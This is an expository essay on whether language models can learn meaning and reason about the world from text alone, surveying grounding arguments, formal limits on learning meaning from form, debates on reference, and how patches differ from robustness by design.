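# Language models that reason about the world from text and are robust by design

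## What is being asked: text, grounding, sentence structure and robustness

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Researchers disagree about whether such a program can learn to reason about the world from text alone, and about whether anyone can build one that stays reliable when the wording of a question or the circumstances behind it change.

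Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on their car. They should drive, because the car has to be there. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put this question to ten models in *The Model Says Walk*, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Such bad advice often reads well. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reply to a similar question that lists reasons for walking and then offers to help organize the rest of the day.

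Ignorance does not seem to explain these failures. Wu and colleagues wrote requests that nobody could carry out as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added prices and distances that invite calculation. Four models sometimes mentioned the problem but went along with the request anyway. When asked directly about the relevant fact in those cases, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The follow-up left out replies that never mentioned the problem, so it cannot show that the models always had the knowledge. Still, a model can evidently write well and have the relevant fact available, yet give useless advice.

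### How a language model learns

Training begins with prediction. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, more than a trillion of them in the largest models, that determine its output) so that the true token would have received a little more probability. Then it moves along and repeats the step, over trillions of tokens. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

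$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_{i} \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the token at position *i*, *k* is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ is the set of parameters. If a text reads "the glass fell and broke" and the model gives "broke" a probability of 0.5, that token adds about −0.7 to the sum. At a probability of 0.05, it adds about −3. The text needs no labels because the correct answer at each position is the token that appears there. When people later use the model, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for later predictions.

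Any pattern that improves prediction raises the sum, whatever the reason the pattern holds. The model can therefore learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no bearing on why the answer is right. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a test made of short everyday questions, suggests that the walking advice arises this way, because walking is the sensible choice in most texts where a destination is close and the model reproduces the usual pairing. This is a conjecture, since Tang studied replies and did not trace the habit to any training text, but it fits the models' errors.

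Training a model only to predict text produces a base model, which continues text and is not much use as an assistant. Developers then finetune it on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that score well. Mathematics and programming allow a more objective signal. A checking program tests whether the code compiles or the solution is correct and returns a reward of, say, +1 or −1, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues credit recent models of this type with raising pass rates on mathematics and science tests to expert level, which makes the trouble with the tires more puzzling.

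Language models now take in images and sound as well as text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model reads detailed images and PDFs. NVIDIA says the pretraining data for Google's Gemma 4 models span web documents, code, images and audio. Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* explains that in one model of that family, small image patches and raw sound waves go straight into the same internal space as the words, and a single network processes them all.

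In the strict sense, a text-only model learns from text without images, sound, sensors or action. Most leading models no longer fit this definition. Even a model that has never received an image has usually learned from human judgments and from programs that check its output, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) treats human feedback as a link to something outside the text. A current model's success is therefore weak evidence of what text alone can teach. Failures are also unclear evidence, because several of the models that recommend walking to the tire shop have learned from pictures of cars.

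### Whether states are about the world, whether sentences steer the answer, and whether behaviour holds

Writers on these models often conflate separate questions, one of which is how text relates to things in the world. Form is the observable side of language, such as the strings of words in a text, apart from what they mean. Grounding is a connection between words or internal states and the things in the world they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system without grounding to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Ma and Narayanan require the connection to be consistent and causal and to reach something outside the symbols, but they do not require a body. On their account, an agent that runs code and finds out whether it works can have grounding.

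A world model is a set of internal states that track how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes, and that the system uses. If a system stored the position of every piece in a chess game but chose its moves without using those positions, they would not be a world model in this sense. Grounding is a separate question, because even if a program tracked a chess game perfectly, it would remain open whether its symbol for a knight refers to any piece on any board.

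Another question is whether a model follows the structure of sentences. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, but a reader who attends to structure gives different answers to "who ran away?" A demanding version of this ability is compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. A system can do this without any grounding. For example, a small logic program can infer "this is a dax" from "every blicket is a dax" and "this is a blicket", even though blickets don't exist. It can do the same with any nouns and over any number of steps.

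A system can also be connected to the world and still ignore the words it is given. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested robot controllers that take in camera images and a written instruction, and so have a connection to the objects in front of them that text-only models lack. One controller was trained on two kinds of scene. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, it completed the instructed task in 98% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects also identified the task, it never completed the instructed task when the test instruction asked for a different task. A controller from another family followed the changed instruction in 28% of these trials, so the result depends on how developers trained the system.

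The controller's behaviour in those scenes illustrates inductive bias, meaning what a learner's design makes it prefer among the explanations that fit its data. During practice, following the instruction and doing what the layout usually called for fitted the data equally well, and no amount of the same data could have separated the two rules. Similarly, the sequence 2, 4, 8 may continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps grow by two. A learner that picks one answer has a preference that did not come from the three numbers. People who want to change how models learn are often arguing about inductive bias, even when they do not use the term.

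The changed instruction was also a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it is given later. Robustness concerns whether behaviour survives such differences, and it has two sides. One test item in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) is a short story to complete, in which a glass is on the floor, Ali bumps the table, and the glass either breaks or doesn't. The correct ending is that it doesn't break, and this should stay the same if the glass is replaced with a vase or a mug. Giving the same answer when an input changes in a way that should not matter is called invariance. If the glass is on the table instead, it could break. A model shows selectivity if it changes its answer when, and only when, a fact that matters has changed.

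Invariance is easy to achieve if nobody checks for selectivity. A one-line program that always returns "doesn't break" gets every floor story right under any rewording, though it contains no information about tables or glass. Li and colleagues designed their main test to catch this. In one of their pairs, changing a single word from "couch" to "lamp" reverses the action that human raters prefer, so a model that merely favours the cautious option gets only one of the two right.

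Models can also be unreliable when the input stays the same. They choose their tokens partly at random, so one correct answer does not guarantee that the next will be correct. Tang asked eight models the same 100 questions repeatedly. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right 80.3% of the time, but it answered only 74% of the questions correctly in every run. For GPT-4o Mini, the weakest on this measure, the figures were 39.7% and 24%.

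### Patches and robustness by design

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer questions about stock. The model correctly gives 408 for 17 times 24, but when asked how many pens there are in seventeen boxes of two dozen each, it answers 384. The developer adds the failed question and its right answer to the training data, and the model now gets the pens right. This is a patch, a repair aimed at failures already found. Other patches include a line added to the prompt, the text that accompanies the user's question, and a filter that catches a known wrong answer. The developer still has no particular reason to expect the right answer when a customer asks about pencils by the gross.

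Another developer has the model turn each question into two numbers and an operation, and passes those to a calculator. The calculation cannot depend on the wording, because the calculator never receives it. This is an example of robustness by design, in which the way a system is built or trained makes it reliable over a whole class of changes, including changes never used to train it. That class has to be stated, because the guarantee may cover only part of the task. Here it covers only the multiplication, so if the model reads "two dozen" as 20, the shop gets a wrong answer even though the multiplication is correct. Much of the difficulty with natural language is in translating the question into numbers and an operation, and nobody has an equivalent of the calculator for that step.

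A patch can work very well on the case that prompted it and still fail when the surrounding text changes. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports on a prompt that led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials. When the experimenters placed the same text inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one and none of 20 with the other.

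The line between the two is less sharp for training than for calculators. Adding one failed question to the training data is a patch, but adding a million varied questions may change the model's preferences in general, and the repair might then hold for wordings that no one wrote down. Only tests on changes that the developer did not train on can distinguish these cases.

### Five positions

Most proposals for getting models to reason soundly and stay reliable start from one of five positions.

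1. Text alone cannot supply meaning, since a learner that meets only form has no route from words to things; the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the case with an imagined octopus that listens in on an undersea cable.
2. Text already carries much of the structure of the world, because people's uses of words reflect how things are related, and a model that predicts text well enough will recover those relations.
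3. Developers must build structure into the system, for instance separate parts for rules, variables or calculation, to give it an inductive bias that prediction does not provide.
4. Models must learn by predicting and acting in worlds, real or simulated, where they can find out what follows from what they do.
5. More data and better training are enough, and today's failures will shrink as both improve.

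The strict claim that text cannot supply meaning is hard to reconcile with the strict claim that text already carries the world's structure. Most other views on these questions can be combined. Someone can think that text teaches a model nearly everything about how things are related and still want it to use a calculator for arithmetic. Someone can also agree with Bender and Koller about text and still expect larger training runs to succeed, because those runs now include images, sound and checked answers. Ma and Narayanan accept that the statistics of text are enough for predicting language, but they argue that an intelligent agent also needs grounding, which they think a program could acquire by acting on the internet.

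## The view that text alone cannot supply meaning

The argument that text cannot supply meaning is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, made it about programs that store facts as strings of symbols and apply rules to them. Such a program can derive "Tibbles is an animal" from "Tibbles is a cat" and "cats are animals" by matching the shapes of the symbols, and it would do the same if every word were a squiggle. Only the people who read the output know what a cat is. Harnad called this kind of interpretation "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" and asked how a system could have an interpretation of its own. Looking a symbol up yields only more symbols, as with the Chinese dictionary. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, describe this as a regress, which Harnad proposed to stop with something that is not a symbol.

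Harnad proposed that words get their meaning through perception. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, the senses produce iconic representations, which are copies of the pattern an object makes on the eye or ear. A learner reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish, say, horses from other things, and attaches the word "horse" to the result. Only a basic stock of words has to be learned this way, since someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. He wanted neural networks to learn the categories and a symbolic system to combine the names.

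If a basic stock is enough, a model that has learned from pictures with captions may already have it, so Harnad's problem is most pressing for text-only models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad aimed only at symbolic programs. Language models are neural networks, so applying his problem even to text-only models takes a separate argument. The philosopher John Searle meant his Chinese Room argument (1980) to count against neural networks too. In it, a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word.

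### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, supplied one (NLU is natural language understanding). They start from a definition. People speak for a purpose, which Bender and Koller call a communicative intent, such as getting someone to open a window. Meaning is a relation between forms and intents:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

*E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents, and *M* contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which someone can use *e* to convey *i*. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Speakers of a language also share a conventional meaning for each expression, which stays the same across its uses. A listener infers the intent from this meaning, the situation and the speaker's state of mind. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a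 hand tucked inside the coat.

The thought experiment puts two English speakers, A and B, on separate uninhabited islands connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island and starts with no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well because it mostly has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus cannot build one because it does not know which objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It sends a compliment that B often used, and A finds it meaningful, assuming that a person wrote it. Bender and Koller say the octopus finally fails when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon.

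Bender and Koller also give two stricter, less dramatic cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any compiler or sample outputs, and then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and separately on photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then asked how many dogs in a given picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, but consider that the point, because the training data lack what the task needs.

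The argument combines a definition with a prediction. If meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, then data that contain only language leave out one side of that relation, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can test the prediction, which is that the octopus will eventually fail to pass as a person. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants handle such requests far better, but they have learned from more than text, and Bender and Koller's claim covers only systems that learn by predicting strings.

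They anticipate the reply that a model reads far more than two islanders' messages. They answer that people keep forming new intents, so without meaning the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that a learner without meanings can only memorize. The logic program that applies its rules to blickets and daxes is a counterexample. Whether a model learns rules of that kind from prediction is an empirical question.

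Bender and Koller also argue from how children learn language. Infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after a short time with a live speaker, but not from television or radio, and toddlers learn more words when a caregiver names what they are already looking at. This is good evidence about children, but it transfers poorly to machines because the amounts of language involved differ so much. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model trains on.

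Bender and Koller's treatment of translation makes their thesis harder to test. By 2020, researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems ever matched the ones that learn from translations, the result would seem to contradict their thesis, but would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. By the same reasoning, any other skill that a text-only model acquired would not require meaning either. This position is consistent, but a user can predict very little about a model's errors from the definition alone.

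### What a learner can work out from assertions

Text can contain evidence of what it means. A programmer may write `x = 3` and, further down, `assert x == 3`, a line that stops the program with an error if the two sides differ. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to hold, so a reader who saw enough of them might work out that the single equals sign stores a value. Bender and Koller accept that code on GitHub contains tests like this, but argue that a learner could use them only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a perfect learner could acquire from assertions.

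They replaced the text with something more generous. The learner may put questions to an oracle, a device that always answers correctly. Each question names two expressions, *e* and *e′*, and a context κ, meaning the text before and after them, and asks whether the expressions have the same value there:

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

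The double brackets stand for the value of an expression in a context, and *L* is the language. The learner must turn each expression into a stored representation using finitely many questions. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has emulated the meanings. The learner only has to find out which expressions share a value, not what the values are.

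This is possible for languages that Merrill and colleagues call strongly transparent, in which every expression has the same value wherever it can legally occur. In plain arithmetic, for example, `2+6` is 8 in any formula. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, ask the oracle whether each one equals `2+6`, and store the position of the first match. The search always ends, because `2+6` is itself in the list. The same search for `4+4` or `8` finds the same first match, so all three expressions get the same number, and the second program only has to compare numbers.

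The method fails when programs contain variables, because the value of `x` depends on what an earlier line assigned to it. Merrill and colleagues prove this with short programs that contain a function `leq()`, which returns whether *n* is less than *M*. Each program contains a different *n*. *M*, which can be any whole number or infinity, is the same in every program, and the learner isn't told its value. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` well enough to determine, for every *n*, whether they are equal.

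Suppose *M* is infinite, and the learner queries the oracle at *n* = 1, 10 and 1,000. Each time, the oracle returns that `leq()` equals `True`. The learner must eventually stop querying and store something, but it would have received the same answers and stored the same thing if *M* had been 1,001. At *n* = 5,000, `leq()` is true if *M* is infinite and false if *M* is 1,001. The second program has the same information in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. More queries only move the problem to a larger number. Emulation therefore becomes uncomputable, in the sense that no algorithm can do it, however much time it has.

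How much this result applies to language models depends on the proof's conditions. Merrill and colleagues compare *M* to a cryptographic key, because a learner that has it can emulate the language. They also note that if *n* has an upper limit, a binary search finds everything the learner needs, in about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. Their definition allows no mistakes, a standard that people don't meet either. The proof also applies to learners that do more than read text. A programmer with eyes and hands who could run the programs only a finite number of times would fail too, unless somebody told them *M*.

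Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural language, but they expect it to be harder than code because words such as "that" can depend on things outside the text, which the oracle never describes. This seems right for pointing words. For most of the rest of a language, the proof does not rule out that a learner with enough assertions would be nearly always correct, which is enough for an assistant.

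### How much one utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, define meaning as Bender and Koller do, as what a speaker intends, but replace the demand for perfection with a probability. In their model, a speaker's context *C* influences the meaning *M* they want to convey, and the speaker chooses an utterance *U* based on both. A listener who shares the context infers a meaning from *U* and *C*, and communication succeeds if it matches *M*. For example, when a builder shouts "Slab!", the coworkers know to bring one, although the word only names the object.

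A text-only listener receives *U* without *C*. A language model turns *U* into internal activations, and a decoder, which can be any function, estimates the intended meaning *M* from them. Because the activations are computed from *U*, they cannot hold more information about *M* than *U* does. The same limit therefore applies to a small model and to a perfect learner with infinite data.

Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit and a choice among four carries two. Cheng and Cotterell split the uncertainty about meaning that remains after the utterance:

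$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

They assume that *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*), the uncertainty left for a listener on the scene, is usually small because people mostly understand each other. *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*) is what the context adds to the utterance. Suppose a kitchen has a red mug, a blue mug, a red bowl and a blue bowl, and the cook is equally likely to want any of them. "Pass the mug" narrows four options to two, so *H*(*M* | *U*) is 1 bit. If only the blue mug is within the helper's reach and the cook means that one, the helper has no uncertainty left, and the whole bit comes from the context.

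To turn bits into a success rate, Cheng and Cotterell use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If *p* is the probability that the decoder names the right meaning and |*M*| is the number of possible meanings, then

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|M| - 1)}$$

where *H*₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. Since *p* appears on both sides, one looks for the largest value that satisfies the inequality. In the kitchen the denominator is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and the answer is about 0.81. At that value *H*₂ is about 0.70, and 1 − 0.30/1.58 is 0.81 again.

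But a helper who hears only "pass the mug" has to guess between two equally likely mugs and will be right half the time. The formula's ceiling of 0.81 is correct but loose, because it depends only on how many bits remain and not on how the probability is spread across the objects. It has to allow for an utterance that leaves one object at 81% and the other three at about 6% each, which also leaves 1 bit but lets a good guesser succeed 81% of the time. So staying under the ceiling is an easy test for a model to pass, and the distance between the model and the ceiling doesn't measure how much better the model could do.

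The experiments check that no decoder exceeds the ceiling. Cheng and Cotterell first built six artificial languages with 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 symbols. Ten symbols have the same meaning in every context. The other five change meaning with the context and carry no information unless the context is known, when they are unambiguous. The languages differ in how often speakers use these shifting symbols. A small neural network, trained on pairs of symbols and meanings, stayed below the ceiling in all six. The ceiling is loose here too. In the language where the fixed symbols make up 60% of use, the best possible decoder is right 64% of the time (all of the fixed symbols and a tenth of the rest), while the formula allows about 80%.

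For real language they used Mandarin, whose speakers often omit a pronoun when the listener can supply it. "Have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" From a collection of television subtitles, they kept the 904,996 lines with exactly one pronoun, spoken or omitted. Speakers omitted it in 20.3% of them. They ran a sample of 50,000 lines through six open models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters, and trained decoders on the models' activations to identify the intended pronoun out of 12. They put the ceiling at 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another. A simple baseline, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", reached 0.85, and none of the models did considerably better.

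The baseline result is more informative than the ceiling. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms of an utterance, the 12 pronouns and the omitted one. If their ceiling rests on that count, it treats every line without a pronoun as the same utterance, whereas the models read the whole line, including the verb. A decoder that used the other words well could then score above 0.94 without violating any theorem. The experiment does show that these models got very little about the missing pronoun from the rest of the line. Three of the six had trained on images as well as text, which made no noticeable difference, presumably because they weren't given the television scene either.

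The last experiment concerns colour, where meanings are points in a continuous space and a decoder succeeds if it comes within a set tolerance of the right point. The data come from a game in which two people see the same three colour chips, and one describes a target chip so that the other can click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. Each dimension of the colour space runs from 0 to 1, and at a tolerance of 0.2 they calculated a ceiling of 0.70. All the models fell below it, as they did at every tolerance tested from 0.01 to 0.75, though the ceiling was very loose at the small ones.

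That ceiling is less certain than the one for pronouns. To apply Fano's inequality to a continuous space, Cheng and Cotterell pick reference points at least two tolerances apart and round each meaning to the nearest one. Their proof assumes that an estimate within tolerance always rounds to the same point as the true meaning, but this fails near the border between two points. Suppose meanings lie on a line from 0 to 4, with a tolerance of 1 and reference points at 0, 2 and 4. A speaker means either 0.99 or 1.01, with equal probability, and the utterance gives no clue which. A decoder that always answers 1 is within tolerance every time. But the true meaning is equally likely to round to 0 or 2, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.77. The theorem needs a repair, perhaps counting neighbouring points as correct too, which would raise the ceiling. The estimate of 0.70 also depends on a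 classifier built on the models' activations, so a better classifier could change it.

None of this affects the pronoun bound, or the basic claim that an utterance without its context often underdetermines what the speaker meant. Whether that claim limits language models is another matter. In the definition of *C*, Cheng and Cotterell include the earlier conversation along with the physical surroundings, and earlier conversation is text. If *T* is the part of the context that someone has written down, the chain rule for information gives

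$$I(M; C \mid U) = I(M; T \mid U) + I(M; C \mid U, T)$$

and only the last term is out of a reader's reach. If the cook had typed "the red mug is in the dishwasher" a minute earlier, the missing bit would be in the transcript. A language model normally reads whole documents and conversations, while the experiments gave the models single lines. Cheng and Cotterell name the effect of added context as work still to do, and they say that models larger than 14 billion parameters, which they could not afford to test, might come closer to the ceiling.

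The limit also applies to people. A native Mandarin speaker who reads a single subtitle with no pronoun lacks the same information, despite a lifetime of perception. So the theorem concerns what a listener has available when interpreting an utterance, whereas Bender and Koller's argument concerns what a learner had during training. Cheng and Cotterell connect the two by reasoning that nobody can learn what they cannot represent. That reasoning holds for the intent behind a single line but not for facts about the world, because facts recur. One line may not show which mug a cook wanted, but a thousand others can still show that mugs hold coffee and break when dropped. The limit also doesn't explain why models advise walking to the tire shop, since that question contains all the necessary words and leaves no real doubt about what the person wants.

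### Whether a language model's words refer

A word refers when it picks out a thing, as "Peano" picks out the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in *Do language models' words refer?* (2024) that a model's words can refer because they inherit the history of human use that links them to things. Baggio and Murphy argue in *On the referential capacity of language models*, a reply posted in 2024 and published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026, that very few words can refer in this way.

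In the 2024 version, Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for proper names and, with reservations, for terms such as "water". They also give a reason to want it to be right. If "Peano" in a model's output referred to nobody, then "Peano taught in Bologna" could be false only under some reader's interpretation, and nobody could fault the output itself. They suspect that Bender and Koller's position has this consequence.

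They then turn to words that do not lead back to an object. The history of "democracy" or "love" ends, if anywhere, in human concepts. "Here", "now" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where. They say a language model has no location for "here" to refer to and cannot intend to refer to one group of people as "us". It can play a character who seems to have such intentions, but the character has no location either. This objection is strong for a program that only continues text, but weaker for an agent that reads its computer's clock and works in a particular folder, since its "now" and "here" have at least something to refer to.

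Baggio and Murphy also object more generally that words do not refer at all. In their view, people use words to refer, and what a word contributes depends on the mind of the person using it. Mandelkern and Linzen contrast a text message with a trail that ants happen to make in the shape of the same sentence. Baggio and Murphy answer that both give a reader identical data, and that the difference lies in the reader, who suspects an intention behind the message. They then imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled out English, which becomes as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They take it as obvious that this would show nothing about reference.

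Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues against the same position without relying on this theory of mind. English speakers' "water" refers to H₂O, which is part of the word's history in a way that an imaginary lookalike liquid is not. But Ostertag argues that a term's history does not, in general, ground what it refers to, so a model cannot acquire reference just by inheriting that history.

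Baggio and Murphy propose to say that a model's text is *about* electrons, in the sense that it has the same subject as a physicist's text, without saying that the model refers to electrons. Readers could then still check a summary for errors, which is what most users need from reference. The proposal also concedes a good deal, because Baggio and Murphy suspect that people's words lack direct contact with the external world too. If they are right, people differ from models in having mental systems that connect language with perception, action and intention, and the dispute becomes about models' internal states. Those who think that text can supply meaning also look to internal states, since many of them hold that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states.

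## The view that text already carries the structure of the world

The people who wrote a model's training text lived among the things they wrote about. Their sentences about snow mention cold, shovels and closed schools because snow is cold, has to be shoveled and closes schools. On the view that text carries the structure of the world, a model that predicts such sentences well ends up with internal states related to one another much as snow, cold and schools are. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make the further philosophical claim that relations of this kind make up most of meaning.

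### Meaning as the role a concept plays

Piantadosi and Hill first question the assumption behind Bender and Koller's octopus, that a learner needs access to the things words refer to. People understand many terms without such access, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". They can point at postage stamps, but Piantadosi and Hill also imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and stamps that exist only as an online record. Since nobody has seen every possible stamp, someone who understands the term must have learned something else, roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered.

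Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory, or conceptual role semantics. It holds that a concept's meaning is its relations to other concepts, which in a mind or a machine are relations between internal states. People can use *f* = *ma* without being able to say what forces and masses ultimately are, because they understand how force, mass and acceleration constrain one another. A change to one concept also changes related concepts. For example, once credit cards became a way to pay, people immediately understood that they could buy stamps with them.

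On this theory, an internal state means "and" if combining it with the states for true and false gives true only when both inputs are true, whatever the state is made of and however it arose. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that to determine whether a model has meanings, one has to examine how its states relate to each other, because its training data and design can't settle the question.

They treat it as an empirical question whether predicting text produces the right relations, but they give a reason for optimism. Human concepts shaped the text, so a learner can try to work back from the text to the concepts, much as one could build a theory of gravity by measuring the moon's movement. They also cite a 1980 result about dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules. It showed that a single recorded quantity can sometimes reveal the shape of a much more complicated system.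 For example, a pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed, but someone who records only the angle can recover the speed by comparing successive readings. In the analogy, text is the recorded quantity and human thought is the system.

The analogy also suggests a possible limit, since recovery works only if every part of the system affects the recorded quantity. A record of one pendulum, however long, will not show what a second pendulum in another room is doing. By the same reasoning, a text-only model would be unable to recover a side of human experience that hardly influences what people write.

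Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters, but treat it as one optional aspect of a concept, like colour. People had a meaning for "water" before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and chemistry enriched the concept. Likewise, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but doesn't know what coconuts look like. They don't claim that models match people, and they think perception and action similar to ours may give machines the most human-like understanding.

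### Reference from a community or from training

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the view that these words can refer to things in the world. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Xie and Alanwar recount two classic externalist arguments. Saul Kripke held that someone names a thing once and a chain of speakers then passes the name on. Hilary Putnam pointed out that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "elm" correctly, because the community includes experts who can. The text that a model learns from has this kind of history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough to connect the model's words with the world. If so, a model could refer to coconuts even if it couldn't find one on a beach, just as Putnam's speaker can refer to elms without being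 able to identify one.

This makes reference easy to get, but also less useful. Someone who can't recognize an elm can still use the word to refer to elms, but they can't help decide which tree to cut down.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects both conceptual role and a community of speakers as sources of meaning for a model's outputs. It argues that the same expression can express different things on different occasions, that only the speaker's intention determines which, and that language models have no such intentions. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a model's output comes from internal states that already have conceptual roles, which gives it an intended meaning of a kind. This seems a reasonable answer for ordinary ambiguity. If a model's states for "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, the states determine the sense without a reader's help.

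In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret them. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding. Only referential grounding connects a system's representation of the word "dog" to actual dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to stored images or sounds of dogs, relational grounding to the words "pet" and "furry", and epistemic grounding to a database of facts about dogs. In communicative grounding, two speakers make sure they are talking about the same animal.

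They argue that referential grounding is the kind that matters, because the other kinds do not solve Harnad's problem. If a word is linked to a stored image, we still have to explain what makes the image an image of a dog. This counts against both Harnad's own solution and conceptual role as a general theory of meaning. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow.

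An internal state is about something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, but it doesn't represent fire, because a representation can be wrong. To account for error, Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow an idea from biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, so a heart that stops is failing to perform its function. Evolution similarly selected certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so they misrepresent when they respond to an edge that isn't there, as in some optical illusions. The second condition is therefore that the state was selected for carrying the information.

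A text-only model can meet the condition about information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts still refer to it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models are connected to the world in the same way, through text that people wrote. The condition about selection is harder to meet, because training on text rewards only the prediction of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is preference tuning, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. If judges rank answers purely by factual accuracy, training strengthens the internal states that help the model answer accurately. Since accuracy depends on the world, those states acquire the function of tracking the world, even if they sometimes fail to do so.

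They argue more tentatively that prediction alone could do this in limited domains. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions. Their clearest evidence is a model trained only on transcripts of a board game.

The main argument is weakest in its reliance on judges, who can only compare an answer with what they believe or can look up. Training therefore strengthens whatever produces answers that judges accept, and if the judges share a false belief, it strengthens the states that repeat it. One could reply that judges are mostly right, so the function concerns the facts, but this needs a principle for choosing between "true" and "looks true to the judges". An example with perfectly accurate judges doesn't supply one. The problem is smaller when a program runs the model's code or checks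 its proof, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, also accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but concludes that the problem remains unsolved.

Another philosopher, Jumbly Grindrod, objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, because many simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive output without having such states.

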